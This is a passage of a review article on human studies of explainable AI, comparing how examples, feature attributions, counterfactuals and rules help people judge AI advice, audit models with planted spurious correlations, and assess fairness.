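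The example format showed four plates that the AI had classed as similar. The other format listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, so that participants could reason from what they knew about those foods. Of the 102 participants, 18 had no AI and got 46% of the plates right, 19 had plain advice and got 68% right, and 65 saw each format for half of the plates and got 74% right overall. Participants who saw explanations did significantly better than those with plain advice (p = 0.02), but anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

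Overall accuracy was similar with the two formats, but they differed on the AI's errors. When the AI was right, people were right 78% of the time with examples and 81% with ingredient lists. When it was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with examples and 48% with lists (p = 0.01). Because each question had two answers, these figures are also the rates at which people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The resulting d′ is 1.1 for examples and 0.8 for lists. Photographs can make an error easy to see. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and comparing the plate with the example pictures revealed the mistake.

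Each person saw only three wrong recommendations per format, so the evidence for the difference is limited. However, the researchers repeated the experiment with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

Although participants missed more errors with ingredient lists, they trusted the AI more with lists than with examples (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred the lists.

Trust and preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide after being shown the plate's true fat content. They predicted equally well with both formats (64%), but this time they trusted the AI more with examples (3.55 against 3.40), and 62% preferred examples. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who predict an AI's answer have to study the explanation, so they like the format that takes less thought, whereas people making their own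 decisions can ignore a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. The experiments did not measure how closely anyone read the explanations.

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules and examples in two experiments with 45 people each. The participants, recruited in the Netherlands, imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system gave advice based on factors such as exercise, sleep and the weather. Rules stated where its advice would change, for instance that it would have recommended a different dose above 30 degrees. Examples described two similar past situations, one in which the present advice had proved right and another in which a different dose had.

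The first experiment tested understanding, with advice that was always right. Compared with people who saw no explanations, people who saw rules were better at picking out the factor that had decided the advice and rated their understanding higher, but they were no better at predicting the advice in new situations. Examples made no significant difference on any of these measures.

In the second experiment, the advice was right two thirds of the time, and participants first practised on 18 situations with feedback. The errors followed a pattern that participants could have learned. For example, the correct dose was higher when the temperature was above 26 degrees, but the system raised it only above 31. A participant who noticed this could have rejected the advice on a day of 28 degrees.

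Over the next 30 situations, people followed the advice more often with rules (p = 0.049) and with examples (p < 0.001) than with no explanation. The two formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.068), nor did accuracy among the three groups (p = 0.19). Both formats therefore made the advice more persuasive, but there was no clear evidence that either helped people learn when to doubt it.

With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The result for rules is also fragile, because it comes from an analysis that left out one participant who followed the advice only a third of the time. How well people thought they could spot wrong advice was almost unrelated to how many correct decisions they made (r = 0.15).

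### Counterfactuals against the other formats

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared feature importance, feature contribution, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals on two tasks. In one, people predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, something most people have some ideas about. In the other, they judged what kind of trees mainly covered an area of land, which few people know how to do. Feature importance ranks the features by how much they matter to the model in general, so every defendant gets the same ranking. Feature contribution is the kind of attribution used in the loan example.

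Wang and Yin asked whether each format improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it when it deserved trust. Many of the formats met none of these criteria on the forest task, while feature contribution did best on the task about defendants. Cau and Spano (2025) summarise the longer version of this work in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They report that feature contribution satisfied more of the criteria than the other formats when people knew something about the subject, whether the model was simple or complex. Casolin and colleagues add that attributions helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, but nearest neighbours did not.

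This is the best result for attributions in any of these comparisons, and it conflicts with the result for birds. A defendant's file has a few named features, such as age and number of previous offences, and a reader can judge whether each deserves its weight, which is harder to do with a highlighted patch of feathers.

Cau and Spano tested the formats on loan decisions, which resemble the defendant task more than the bird task. Their 288 online participants each decided on eight loan applications with eleven features, after eight practice cases with feedback. One of six equal groups had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the other four saw the same plus one type of explanation: attributions, rules, the three most similar past applications, or three counterfactual versions of the application. The researchers told participants the model's accuracy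 on test data, 83%, but chose the eight applications so that it was right on only five.

Cau and Spano expected attributions to do best, but no format made a significant difference to accuracy by their strict threshold (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by attributions (p = 0.035). They still conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy, and a follow-up analysis gives this some support. It suggests that the odds of a correct decision were about 2.4 times as high with counterfactuals as in the comparison group when the AI was wrong, and hardly different when it was right.

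That would be a gain in judgement, since people would be rejecting more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. But the baseline appears to be the group that had no AI, and Cau and Spano report no significant advantage of any format over plain advice. They also ran many follow-up tests, and some will look promising by chance. The hint is more interesting, though, because examples and counterfactuals were displayed almost identically, as three rows of borrower data with the differing values highlighted, and examples had no measurable effect. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions.

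All the groups with AI found the task hard. Together they made about 52% of their decisions correctly, while accepting every prediction would have given 62.5%. They agreed with 77% of the wrong predictions and only 69% of the right ones. The confidence scores probably explain much of this, because people followed confident predictions far more often, and in these eight cases the AI had low confidence in three of its five right predictions and high confidence in two of its three wrong ones. These misleading scores appeared on the same screen as the explanations and may have hidden benefits that the explanations would show alongside more reliable scores.

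The AI's confidence also mattered in a 2023 stock-trading experiment that Cau and Spano describe. When the AI was wrong but highly confident, people over-relied on it more often with examples than with attributions or rules.

Counterfactuals gave no clear advantage when they were added to attributions in Lee and Chew's stroke experiment, or when they replaced attributions in the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues.

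### Results by study

The table counts a format as better if people who used it accepted more correct advice, rejected more incorrect advice or made more accurate decisions, regardless of which format they preferred. For Wang and Yin, the table gives the number of their criteria that each format met.

| Study | Task | Winner | Loser | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, 2020 | Fat in food | Examples, on wrong advice | Ingredient lists, on wrong advice | Right advice and overall accuracy |
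| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021 | Everyday pictures | Examples | Grad-CAM heatmaps | Examples and a confidence score alone |
| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021 | Dog breeds | Confidence score alone | Examples | None reported |
| van der Waa and colleagues, 2021 | Insulin doses | None | None | Accuracy with rules, examples and plain advice |
| Wang and Yin, 2021 | Reoffending | Attributions for the present case | The other three formats | None reported |
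| Wang and Yin, 2021 | Forest cover | None | None | Many formats met no criterion |
| Du and colleagues, 2022 | Clinical advice | None | None | Acceptance rates with attributions and examples |
| Humer and colleagues | Image classification | Examples, on wrong advice | None | Attributions had no significant effect |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Incomes | Examples | Attributions | None reported |
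| Lee and Chew, 2023 | Stroke exercises | Attributions with counterfactuals, on wrong advice | Attributions with counterfactuals, on right advice | Therapists' ability to tell right advice from wrong |
| Stock-trading experiment, 2023 | Share trading | Attributions and rules, on confident wrong advice | Examples, on confident wrong advice | None reported |
| Casolin and colleagues, 2024 | Bird species | Examples over attributions, on right advice | Examples against plain advice, on wrong advice | Final accuracy |
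| Cau and Spano, 2025 | Loans | None | None | Accuracy with all four formats |
| Röber and colleagues, 2026 | House prices | None | None | Accuracy with attributions and both kinds of counterfactual |

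## Why do the side-by-side tests disagree?

Examples worked better than attributions when people predicted strangers' incomes, but they were no better than plain advice when people identified birds. Chen and colleagues, who ran the income study, asked participants to think aloud, so they recorded how people used each format. Several features of their study's design may explain why other teams got different results.

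### Thinking aloud about incomes and professions

The researchers chose 26 people from 237 volunteers recruited through Twitter and a large technology company's message boards. Nearly three quarters had a graduate degree, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Half the participants judged whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000, using nine facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours. The other half read short online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

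Each person practised on five cases with feedback, decided 16 cases alone, and then decided the same 16 again with the AI's prediction while thinking aloud. In eight of these, the prediction came with LIME attributions, shown as a bar chart of the facts or as coloured words in the biography. In the other eight, it came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each shown with its true answer and the AI's prediction for it. The AI was right on ten of the 16 cases (62.5%), although the two models scored 80.8% and 75.4% on test data.

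The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The figures for right and wrong advice are calculated from the published counts.

| Cases | Alone | With attributions | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, all | 61.1 | 60.6 | 71.1 |
| Incomes, AI right | 73 | 86 | 91 |
| Incomes, AI wrong | 41 | 18 | 38 |
| Professions, all | 60.0 | 64.4 | 71.2 |
| Professions, AI right | 68 | 89 | 85 |
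| Professions, AI wrong | 47 | 23 | 49 |

With examples, people were more accurate than either they or the AI were alone, which is called complementary performance. The gain over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) and borderline for incomes (p = 0.07). Each row is based on only 13 people, and the researchers ask readers to treat the numbers as exploratory.

When the AI was wrong, people with attributions did about half as well as they had alone. But nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so much of that drop may be due to the prediction itself. The study shows that people followed more wrong advice with attributions than with examples, but not whether either format is better or worse than plain advice.

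### How people came to overrule the AI

In the recordings, people drew on three kinds of intuition, each of which gave them a way to overrule the AI. Some had a strong feeling about the answer, such as a participant who ignored a prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods are well paid. People without such a feeling studied the explanation more closely and usually accepted the prediction if they found nothing wrong with it.

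People also had intuitions about features. With attributions, they compared the AI's weights with their own, and sometimes rejected a right answer because, for example, they thought occupation counted for too little. With examples, they asked whether the neighbours were similar and what any differences would change. One participant rejected "teacher" for a person whose biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, because both neighbours were professors whose biographies also mentioned such venues.

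The last kind of intuition was about where AI systems fail. If the AI had misjudged a similar person, participants became suspicious of its current prediction. Attributions gave a weaker warning when the weights in both directions were about equal, and few people noticed it.

Attributions also seem to have made people rely less on their own judgement. One participant said that the coloured words made them "think less". In 18 cases, people shown attributions had answered correctly on their own but then followed a wrong prediction. In eight of these cases they admitted they had little idea of the answer, in six they found the explanation reasonable, and in four they disagreed with it.

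Participants did not recognise which format they did better with. Eleven preferred attributions, ten preferred examples and five had no preference, but seven of the eleven who preferred attributions had done better with examples.

### Did the neighbours' true answers make the difference?

A neighbour's true answer gives people information that a feature attribution does not contain. If the loan officer learns that a borrower with almost the same file repaid his loan, she has evidence about the applicant beyond the model's score. If she also learns that the model would have refused that borrower, she knows that it has made a mistake on a similar case.

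Someone who copied the nearest neighbour's true answer would have been right on 63% of the incomes and 60% of the professions, about as often as the AI. A second, equally accurate source can still help if it makes different mistakes. For example, if three judges are each right 62% of the time and err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time. The person, the AI and the neighbours did not err independently, so the real gain from adding the neighbours' answers would be smaller.

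The published counts show where the advantage of examples came from. This table combines both tasks and covers only the cases where the AI was wrong.

| Shown with the wrong prediction | Decisions | Right when alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 78 | 40% | 21% |
| Examples, AI wrong on both neighbours | 23 | 65% | 87% |
| Examples, AI wrong on one neighbour or neither | 55 | 42% | 25% |

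Examples helped people resist wrong advice much better than attributions did, but only when the examples showed that the AI had misjudged both neighbours. In the other cases, people did almost as badly with examples as with attributions. The AI never misjudged both neighbours in the 130 decisions where its advice was right, so misjudging both was a reliable sign that its advice was wrong.

This is strong circumstantial evidence that the true answers mattered, because without them people could not have seen the AI's earlier mistakes. But it is not a direct test. The cases with two misjudged neighbours arose by chance, and people found them easier to begin with, as the first column of percentages shows.

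Casolin and colleagues showed participants neighbouring birds without species names, so they could see that two birds looked like the one in question, but not whether the AI had ever mistaken one species for another. Wang and Yin's participants could not see mistakes either because, according to Chen and colleagues, the study used only examples that the model had classified correctly, always one from the predicted class and one from another.

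The designs therefore fit the results, but this explanation is an inference across studies, because none of the three teams showed the same neighbours with and without their true answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers related support by reanalysing an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people looked for fake hotel reviews. Information about the AI's accuracy did more than heatmaps to help people tell when the AI was the better judge. The suggested reason is that accuracy relates the advice to the truth, while a heatmap describes only the advice.

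True answers can't be the whole story, because example pictures exposed some errors without them in the 2020 food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

### When the examples contradict the advice

If people treat a mismatch between the examples and the advice as a warning, a misleading mismatch should make them doubt correct advice. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) had 136 people identify birds with AI advice. They varied whether the explanations were correct and how assertively the AI gave its advice, and compared people with different levels of expertise. Some explanations described the bird's features in words, and others were example pictures.

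As Casolin and colleagues summarise the results, examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly deceptive. People may have used the examples to decide quickly whether to trust the AI, instead of comparing them with the bird. Someone doing this would reject a correct suggestion if the pictures beside it showed the wrong species.

Examples that matched the advice caused a different problem. In this experiment, an explanation counted as correct if it matched the AI's suggestion, even when the suggestion was wrong. When the AI suggested the wrong species, correct examples of that species misled experts more easily than other participants. Perhaps experts could see the real resemblance between the two birds and gave it weight, though that is a guess.

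These results limit what can be concluded from the income study. The strongest warning there, two misjudged neighbours, appeared only when the AI was wrong. A single misjudged neighbour was less reliable, since it also appeared in 37 of the 130 decisions where the advice was right. If a retrieval system often returns poor neighbours for right answers, people who look for mismatches will reject good advice. Morrison and colleagues also did not compare the two formats directly, because words and pictures carry different information. *Imperfections of XAI*, a later paper by Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, largely the same team, argues that research on incorrect advice has neglected incorrect explanations.

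### Did thinking aloud make people more careful?

Casolin and colleagues suggest that examples, which many people find harder to use than highlighted features, might work only if something makes people engage with them. Participants in the income study thought aloud on a video call while a moderator listened, whereas most people in the bird experiment were working for course credit or a small online payment.

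Attention affects reliance. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and that people used them more often when good performance paid better. Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by adding steps that slowed people down, although people disliked the extra effort.

But attention alone can't explain the income result, since the same people also thought aloud with attributions and still accepted most of the wrong advice. Attention would have to help people more with examples than with attributions, which is possible because comparing two strangers' files seems to take more work than reading a bar chart. Testing this would require one group to think aloud and another to work in silence with the same examples, and neither team did that.

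### Pictures, tables and prior knowledge

People can compare two pictures at a glance but need longer to compare two rows of census data. This ease of comparison seems to have helped in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where people made far better decisions with photographs of leaves than with charts.

Examples did badly with birds and well with incomes, the opposite of what we would expect if that were the main reason for the conflict. As with the dog breeds, quickly comparing similar species can seem to confirm a wrong answer. Text may also have an advantage over pictures, because a neighbouring biography can teach the reader a new clue. One participant learned from a neighbouring biography that an organisation in the biography they were judging was connected with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

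The AI's accuracy doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree either. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases in the income study and 58% in the bird study, and people working alone scored about 60% in both. Accuracy may matter in other comparisons. Many participants in the experiment by Morrison and colleagues were much less accurate than the AI, so following its advice was a good policy whatever the explanation showed.

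Prior knowledge has more support as an explanation, though the evidence is mixed. In the bird study, the format affected reliance only among the stronger participants, and examples made them give up more right answers. Chen and colleagues expect examples to be especially useful to people who know little, because noticing the AI's past mistakes takes no expertise. The accuracy of their five weakest participants rose from 43.8% alone to 52.5% with examples. However, people chosen for a low score usually do better the next time anyway, and these five were still less accurate than the AI.

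Knowing different things from the AI may matter more than knowing a lot. Participants whose own answers agreed with the AI's more often tended to do worse with attributions (r = −0.34 for incomes and −0.41 for professions), but examples showed almost no such link. Someone who makes the same mistakes as the AI has little chance of catching them. With 13 people per task, these correlations are only suggestive.

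Neither study controlled how much participants knew. The closest to a controlled test is Celar and Byrne's, which gave people the same problems about a familiar topic, alcohol, or a less familiar one, chemicals. Familiarity improved people's predictions but did not change which type of explanation worked better. However, the study compared causal and counterfactual statements, not examples and attributions.

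### Does the choice of measure create the conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has no agreed definition of appropriate reliance, and that a gain in accuracy may mean only that explanations persuaded people to trust the AI blindly. For example, Lai and Tan concluded from a hotel-review experiment that people made better decisions when the AI gave them more information and direction. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which reanalyzes the experiment, points out that the AI was consistently better than the people, so the experiment was a poor test of whether the two could do better together.

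The income and bird studies also used different measures, but their results still conflict when the same measures are applied to both. The income study compared accuracy with and without the AI, while the bird study calculated RAIR and RSR. Both can also be calculated from the income study's published counts, with its two tasks combined. RAIR was 71% with attributions and 62% with examples, while RSR was 42% with attributions and 63% with examples. Examples therefore made people less likely to adopt right advice and much more likely to keep their own right answers. In the bird study, examples had the opposite effect on both measures.

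The levels are hard to compare, though. People in the bird study saw the advice immediately after answering, and kept most of their correct answers. Participants in the income study decided all 16 cases before seeing any advice and often did not notice that the cases were repeats, so they were not defending an answer they remembered. Some of their changes of mind may have been inconsistency. Each of the four percentages is based on only 31 to 42 decisions.

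### Could language models stand in for participants?

Running all the missing comparisons with people would be slow and expensive. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, asked whether multimodal language models, which accept both text and images, could stand in for human participants. They ran adaptations of five earlier experiments on 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemma and Qwen. They correlated each model's ranking of the explanations with the original participants' ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

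| Original experiment | Result with people | Models with a positive correlation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | Ratings by similar viewers were the most persuasive | 14 of 14 | 0.76 |
| Learning a decision rule | Counterfactual, then causal, then no explanation | 13 of 14 | 0.71 |
| Predicting incomes | Examples, then no AI, then attributions | 14 of 14 | 0.67 |
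| Improving a diabetes model | Information about the data and the model together was best | 12 of 14 | 0.57 |
| Responding to a refused loan | People were less willing to make larger changes | 14 of 14 | 0.51 |

For the income task, the researchers rebuilt the cases because the originals were not available. Each model made 416 decisions per condition, in 26 batches of 16. Four models reproduced the human ranking exactly, and nine had a correlation of 0.5 with it. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because three conditions can be ranked in only six ways and half of those give a positive correlation. A model could score 0.5 and still do better without the AI than with examples. The human ranking is also uncertain, because people did almost equally well alone (61.1% correct) and with attributions (60.6%).

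People identified the professions so well without help that the models and explanations could do little to improve their answers, and the researchers left that task out of the main results.

The simulation also can't isolate the effect of showing the neighbours' true answers, because every model that saw neighbours saw those answers too. It can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the AI's prediction either, because the models that got no explanation got no AI advice at all, and the same was true of the tests with people.

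Adding the missing conditions would be easy, but the models may be least reliable on the disputes that most need settling. Across 26 pairs of conditions, more models ranked the two conditions in the same order as people did when the difference between the human averages was larger (a correlation of 0.54). The side-by-side tests disagree about small differences, often a few points in accuracy. Kenny and colleagues don't expect models to replace user tests, and suggest using models to choose which explanations to test on people. A simulated comparison of neighbours with and without true answers could help plan the human experiment, but it would show how models use those answers, not whether people notice them.

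## Do examples and counterfactuals help people spot unfair or badly trained models?

A loan officer judges one piece of advice at a time, while someone else at the bank, perhaps an auditor, has to decide whether officers should use the model at all. The two tasks differ because a model can give right answers for bad reasons. Suppose one hospital prints a tag on its X-rays and treats most of the serious cases. A model that learns to look for the tag will be right about most of those patients and do well on test images from the same hospital, but it will fail at another hospital. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it, is called a spurious correlation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a real model for detecting hip fractures that relied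 on the type of scanner.

RAIR and RSR don't measure success at this task, since the auditor has no single answer to accept or reject. She succeeds if she rejects faulty models and approves sound ones. An auditor who distrusts every model would catch all the faulty ones without learning anything from the explanations, so a good experiment needs both faulty and sound models.

### Seeming unfair and being found unfair

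In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how just people thought automated decisions were. They compared four styles of explanation: feature influence (an attribution), sensitivity (a counterfactual), case-based (a similar past case) and statistics for the groups the person belongs to.

Explanation style mattered mainly when the same participants saw several styles. When people saw one style repeatedly, differences between the scenarios hid any effect of the explanation. Loan applicants normally get one explanation, so a difference that appears when people compare styles may not matter to them. Participants also objected that the decisions were arbitrary, judged people by generalisations or offended their dignity. These objections apply to a fair model as much as to an unfair one. Binns and colleagues conclude that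 there may be no best way to explain such decisions.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested the same four styles with more than 160 crowd workers. The decisions came from data on COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants considered some styles inherently less fair. This doesn't show that those styles help people find unfair decisions, because a style could make every decision seem less fair. Showing that would require participants to rate the affected decisions as less fair than the others. According to Jude (2020), a student who reviewed the paper for a university course, the researchers looked at unfairness in the model as a whole and at unequal effects in particular cases. Dodge and colleagues report that different styles may be better at exposing each of these problems.

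To see why, suppose the loan model also deducts five points from everyone who lives in one district, although people there repay as reliably as people elsewhere with the same files. The table shows what two refused applicants from the district might learn in this invented example.

| Explanation | Applicant with 47 points (52 without the deduction) | Applicant with 31 points (36 without the deduction) |
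|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Living elsewhere would have led to approval | Living elsewhere would have made no difference |
| Feature influence | The district cost her 5 points | The district cost her 5 points |
| Case-based | A person from elsewhere with the same file was approved | A person from elsewhere with the same file was refused |
| Group statistics | The model refuses 45% of applicants from the district and 35% of others | The same |

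The sensitivity explanation exposes unequal treatment of similar applicants most directly, but only for those whom the deduction pushed below 50. An auditor who checked only people like the second applicant would conclude that the district didn't matter. The case-based explanation works only if the software retrieves someone from another district. If the distance measure includes the district, it will tend to return applicants from the same district, who lost the same five points. The group statistics show a gap but not its cause, because people in the district might also earn less.

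A sensitivity explanation can also test the wrong feature. If the model uses the district as a stand-in for ethnic origin, changing only the applicant's recorded ethnicity won't affect the advice, and the model will look fair.

### A chart of the model's bias

People who notice a bias may still not decide more fairly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluations of fairness explanations usually measure what people think of the AI. They tried to measure decisions instead. In their experiment, 48 Americans, half of them black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women, decided whether to grant parole to people from the COMPAS data. Each participant decided without AI advice, with advice only, and with advice and a chart of the AI's bias, in varying order. The researchers used the same criminal histories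 for black and white men and women, so that all groups reoffended at the same rate.

The chart shows a gap between groups and does not compare like cases. The gap is

S = TP/(TP + FP) for white people − TP/(TP + FP) for black people

where TP counts those whom the AI correctly expected to reoffend and FP those whom it wrongly expected to. If 60% of its warnings about white people are right and 45% of those about black people, S is 15 points. Bars then show each feature's share of the gap. To work out a share, software can shuffle one feature's values among the people and calculate S again. If shuffling the number of earlier crimes reduces the gap from 15 points to 5, that feature contributes 10.

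Daish and colleagues simulated the advice rather than using a real model, and the advice was right half the time. They generated the charts at random, with equal numbers showing high and low bias, so the charts gave no information about whether a particular recommendation was right.

Participants were equally accurate in all three conditions (about 60%). The researchers measured each person's fairness by the absolute difference between their results for black and white candidates, and between their results for men and women. These differences were smallest with the chart, and seven of the ten comparisons across conditions were statistically significant. However, participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with plain advice and 32 with the chart, and absolute differences shrink with more decisions. Someone who judges black and white candidates equally well may still get three of four right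 in one group and two of four in the other, a gap of 25 points.

The table compares the published gaps with those expected from a person who treats both races alike. The expected gaps are based on the assumption that 60% of decisions are right and half are denials. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap in accuracy | Expected by chance | Gap in denials | Expected by chance |
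|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 27 | 27.1 | 27 |
| Plain advice | 16 | 16.7 | 19 | 18.8 | 20 |
| Advice with bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 | 14.4 | 14 |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the pattern. Daish and colleagues report that the unequal numbers had no significant effect in a simulation they ran beforehand, but these figures suggest that the experiment showed no improvement in fairness.

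They also report that people's parole denials were right more often with the chart (62.8%) than with plain advice (53.5%) or alone (45.3%). Half of the candidates reoffended and people got about 60% of their decisions right, so at least 55% of all denials made alone must have been right. The published 45.3% is an average over participants, so people who denied parole to nobody, or to only one or two candidates, may have pulled it down. Denying so few is more likely when people make eight decisions than when they make 32.

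Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart (56.6%) as without it (58.9%). The chart showed how biased the AI was and which group it disadvantaged, but participants answered questions about these correctly 65% and 60% of the time, respectively. They also rated the version with the chart lower for ease of use (65 out of 100) than plain advice (73).

### Models trained to make a known mistake

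Researchers can test whether people spot bad training by building a fault into a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did this with feature attributions. They trained a classifier of ten dog breeds on pictures that always showed each breed against its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and a highway for pugs. They also made a sound model and three with other faults, such as random training labels.

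The 54 participants, most of whom had machine learning experience, imagined testing the models for a company that sold them. They saw pictures with each model's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. Depending on the kind of heatmap, the median rating was 3 or 4 for the sound model, 2 or 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for the one trained on random labels. Most noticed that the heatmaps for the background model did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

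Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because the labels were wrong. The background model was harder to spot because the researchers tested it on pictures with the same backgrounds, where its labels would mostly have looked right. No group saw the labels without heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps helped.

The 2022 study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added such a group and two more kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, as with the SMILY sliders. The other was a list of the most influential training cases, estimated with influence functions.

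The researchers planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single class: a small text tag, stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they added it to pictures the model had put in other classes and measured the share that switched to the class with the planted signal. They called a model faulty if this share was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1.

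Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Shown with the labels | Unaware, sound model | Unaware, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
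| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training cases | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, nobody firmly rejected the faulty model. People who saw any of the explanations rated it 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only labels, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. Among people who knew what to look for, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2.

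Influential cases were the least helpful for spotting faulty models. People who saw them gave every model a median rating of 3, so they became more hesitant about sound and faulty models alike. However, medians on a five-point scale could hide a small difference between models.

### Why the faults stayed hidden

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer, and the results help explain these ratings. On ordinary pictures, which are what people testing a model usually look at, neither the concept scores nor the ranking of training cases differed detectably between sound and faulty models. For example, a model that assigns hand X-rays to stages of growth might have learned to associate a hospital tag with children before puberty. If an auditor checks an X-ray without a tag, the model has to rely on the bones, and the training cases ranked as most influential look normal.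 More of those cases have tags if she checks an X-ray with a tag, but she will only think to do that if she already suspects the tag.

Even then the list may mislead the auditor. Researchers sometimes judge such lists by how many of the top cases belong to the same class as the picture being explained, and this score went up for the faulty models. An auditor who saw only pre-puberty hands beside a pre-puberty hand would probably be reassured, even though the tag was the reason they were listed together.

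The heatmaps also gave false alarms. On X-rays with the tag, they highlighted it for faulty models, but often for sound ones too. An auditor who treated every highlighted tag as proof of a fault would reject sound models.

A blurred background was harder to find than a tag. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. A heatmap can mark a tag, but it cannot clearly show that the model relies on a blur spread over the whole background. Concept scores were also poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

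Influential cases might have an advantage here, because someone shown a row of blurred pictures could notice what they have in common. In a first test for the 2020 paper, 91% of the training cases ranked most influential for a picture had the planted background. The 2022 ratings give little reason to expect people to notice this unaided. Neither study tested counterfactuals or nearest neighbours.

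### Inspecting neighbours and editing a heartbeat

Doctors in another experiment could explore a model as well as look at explanations. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh and colleagues (2021) used a network that sorted single heartbeats into one normal and three abnormal classes. Its overall accuracy was 98.3%, but 89% of the beats were normal, so calling every beat normal would have scored 89%. The network got only about 70% right in each of the two rarest classes.

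The interface found the 50 nearest training beats in the network's embedding and showed how many belonged to each class. The user could select some of them and overlay their traces, which merged into almost a single line if the neighbours agreed. The user could also use an editor to create counterfactuals by stretching, compressing, amplifying or dampening all or part of the beat, and see how the neighbours changed. A doctor who thinks the model called a beat abnormal because it was narrow can test this by widening it.

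Three final-year medical students and 11 physicians, recruited through the researchers' contacts, thought aloud while using three versions. The comparison version gave the predicted class, its probability and LIME highlights on the trace. Each version had 12 beats, four of them misclassified. The table shows how often, on average, participants agreed with the prediction. The d′ values are calculated from these averages.

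| Version | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64% | 73% | −0.25 |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Neighbours with editor | 67% | 50% | 0.44 |

With highlights, people agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones. Seven people first leaned towards the correct class, then persuaded themselves that the model's answer was right. With neighbours, people agreed with fewer wrong predictions and no fewer right ones, as would be expected if their judgement had improved. As in the income study by Chen and colleagues, the neighbours were shown with their true classes, which could conflict with the model's advice.

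Still, the comparison is small, with 56 judgements behind each percentage for wrong predictions. Suresh and colleagues report no significance test, and nobody saw the prediction on its own. Participants often said they wanted more information instead of rejecting a wrong prediction outright. The editor always came last, when participants had more practice, and it did not improve the agreement figures further.

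It did help people test ideas about the model. Ten of the 14 participants changed a beat to check a specific guess, and some made small changes to see whether the prediction was stable. One participant saw the prediction change quickly from abnormal to normal and began to doubt that the model could tell the two apart. The students often could not think of anything to test.

Participants were also good at noticing oddities in the data. Some neighbours looked alike but had different labels because the people who labelled them had also seen the beats before and after, and one participant guessed this. But nobody guessed why other neighbours looked nothing like the beat in question. The network had been trained on few examples of the rare classes, so it often returned dissimilar beats for them. Participants sensibly relied on the model less when this happened, but did not realise that the class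 was rare in the training data. They understood this at once when the researchers explained it afterwards.

### What it takes to find a fault

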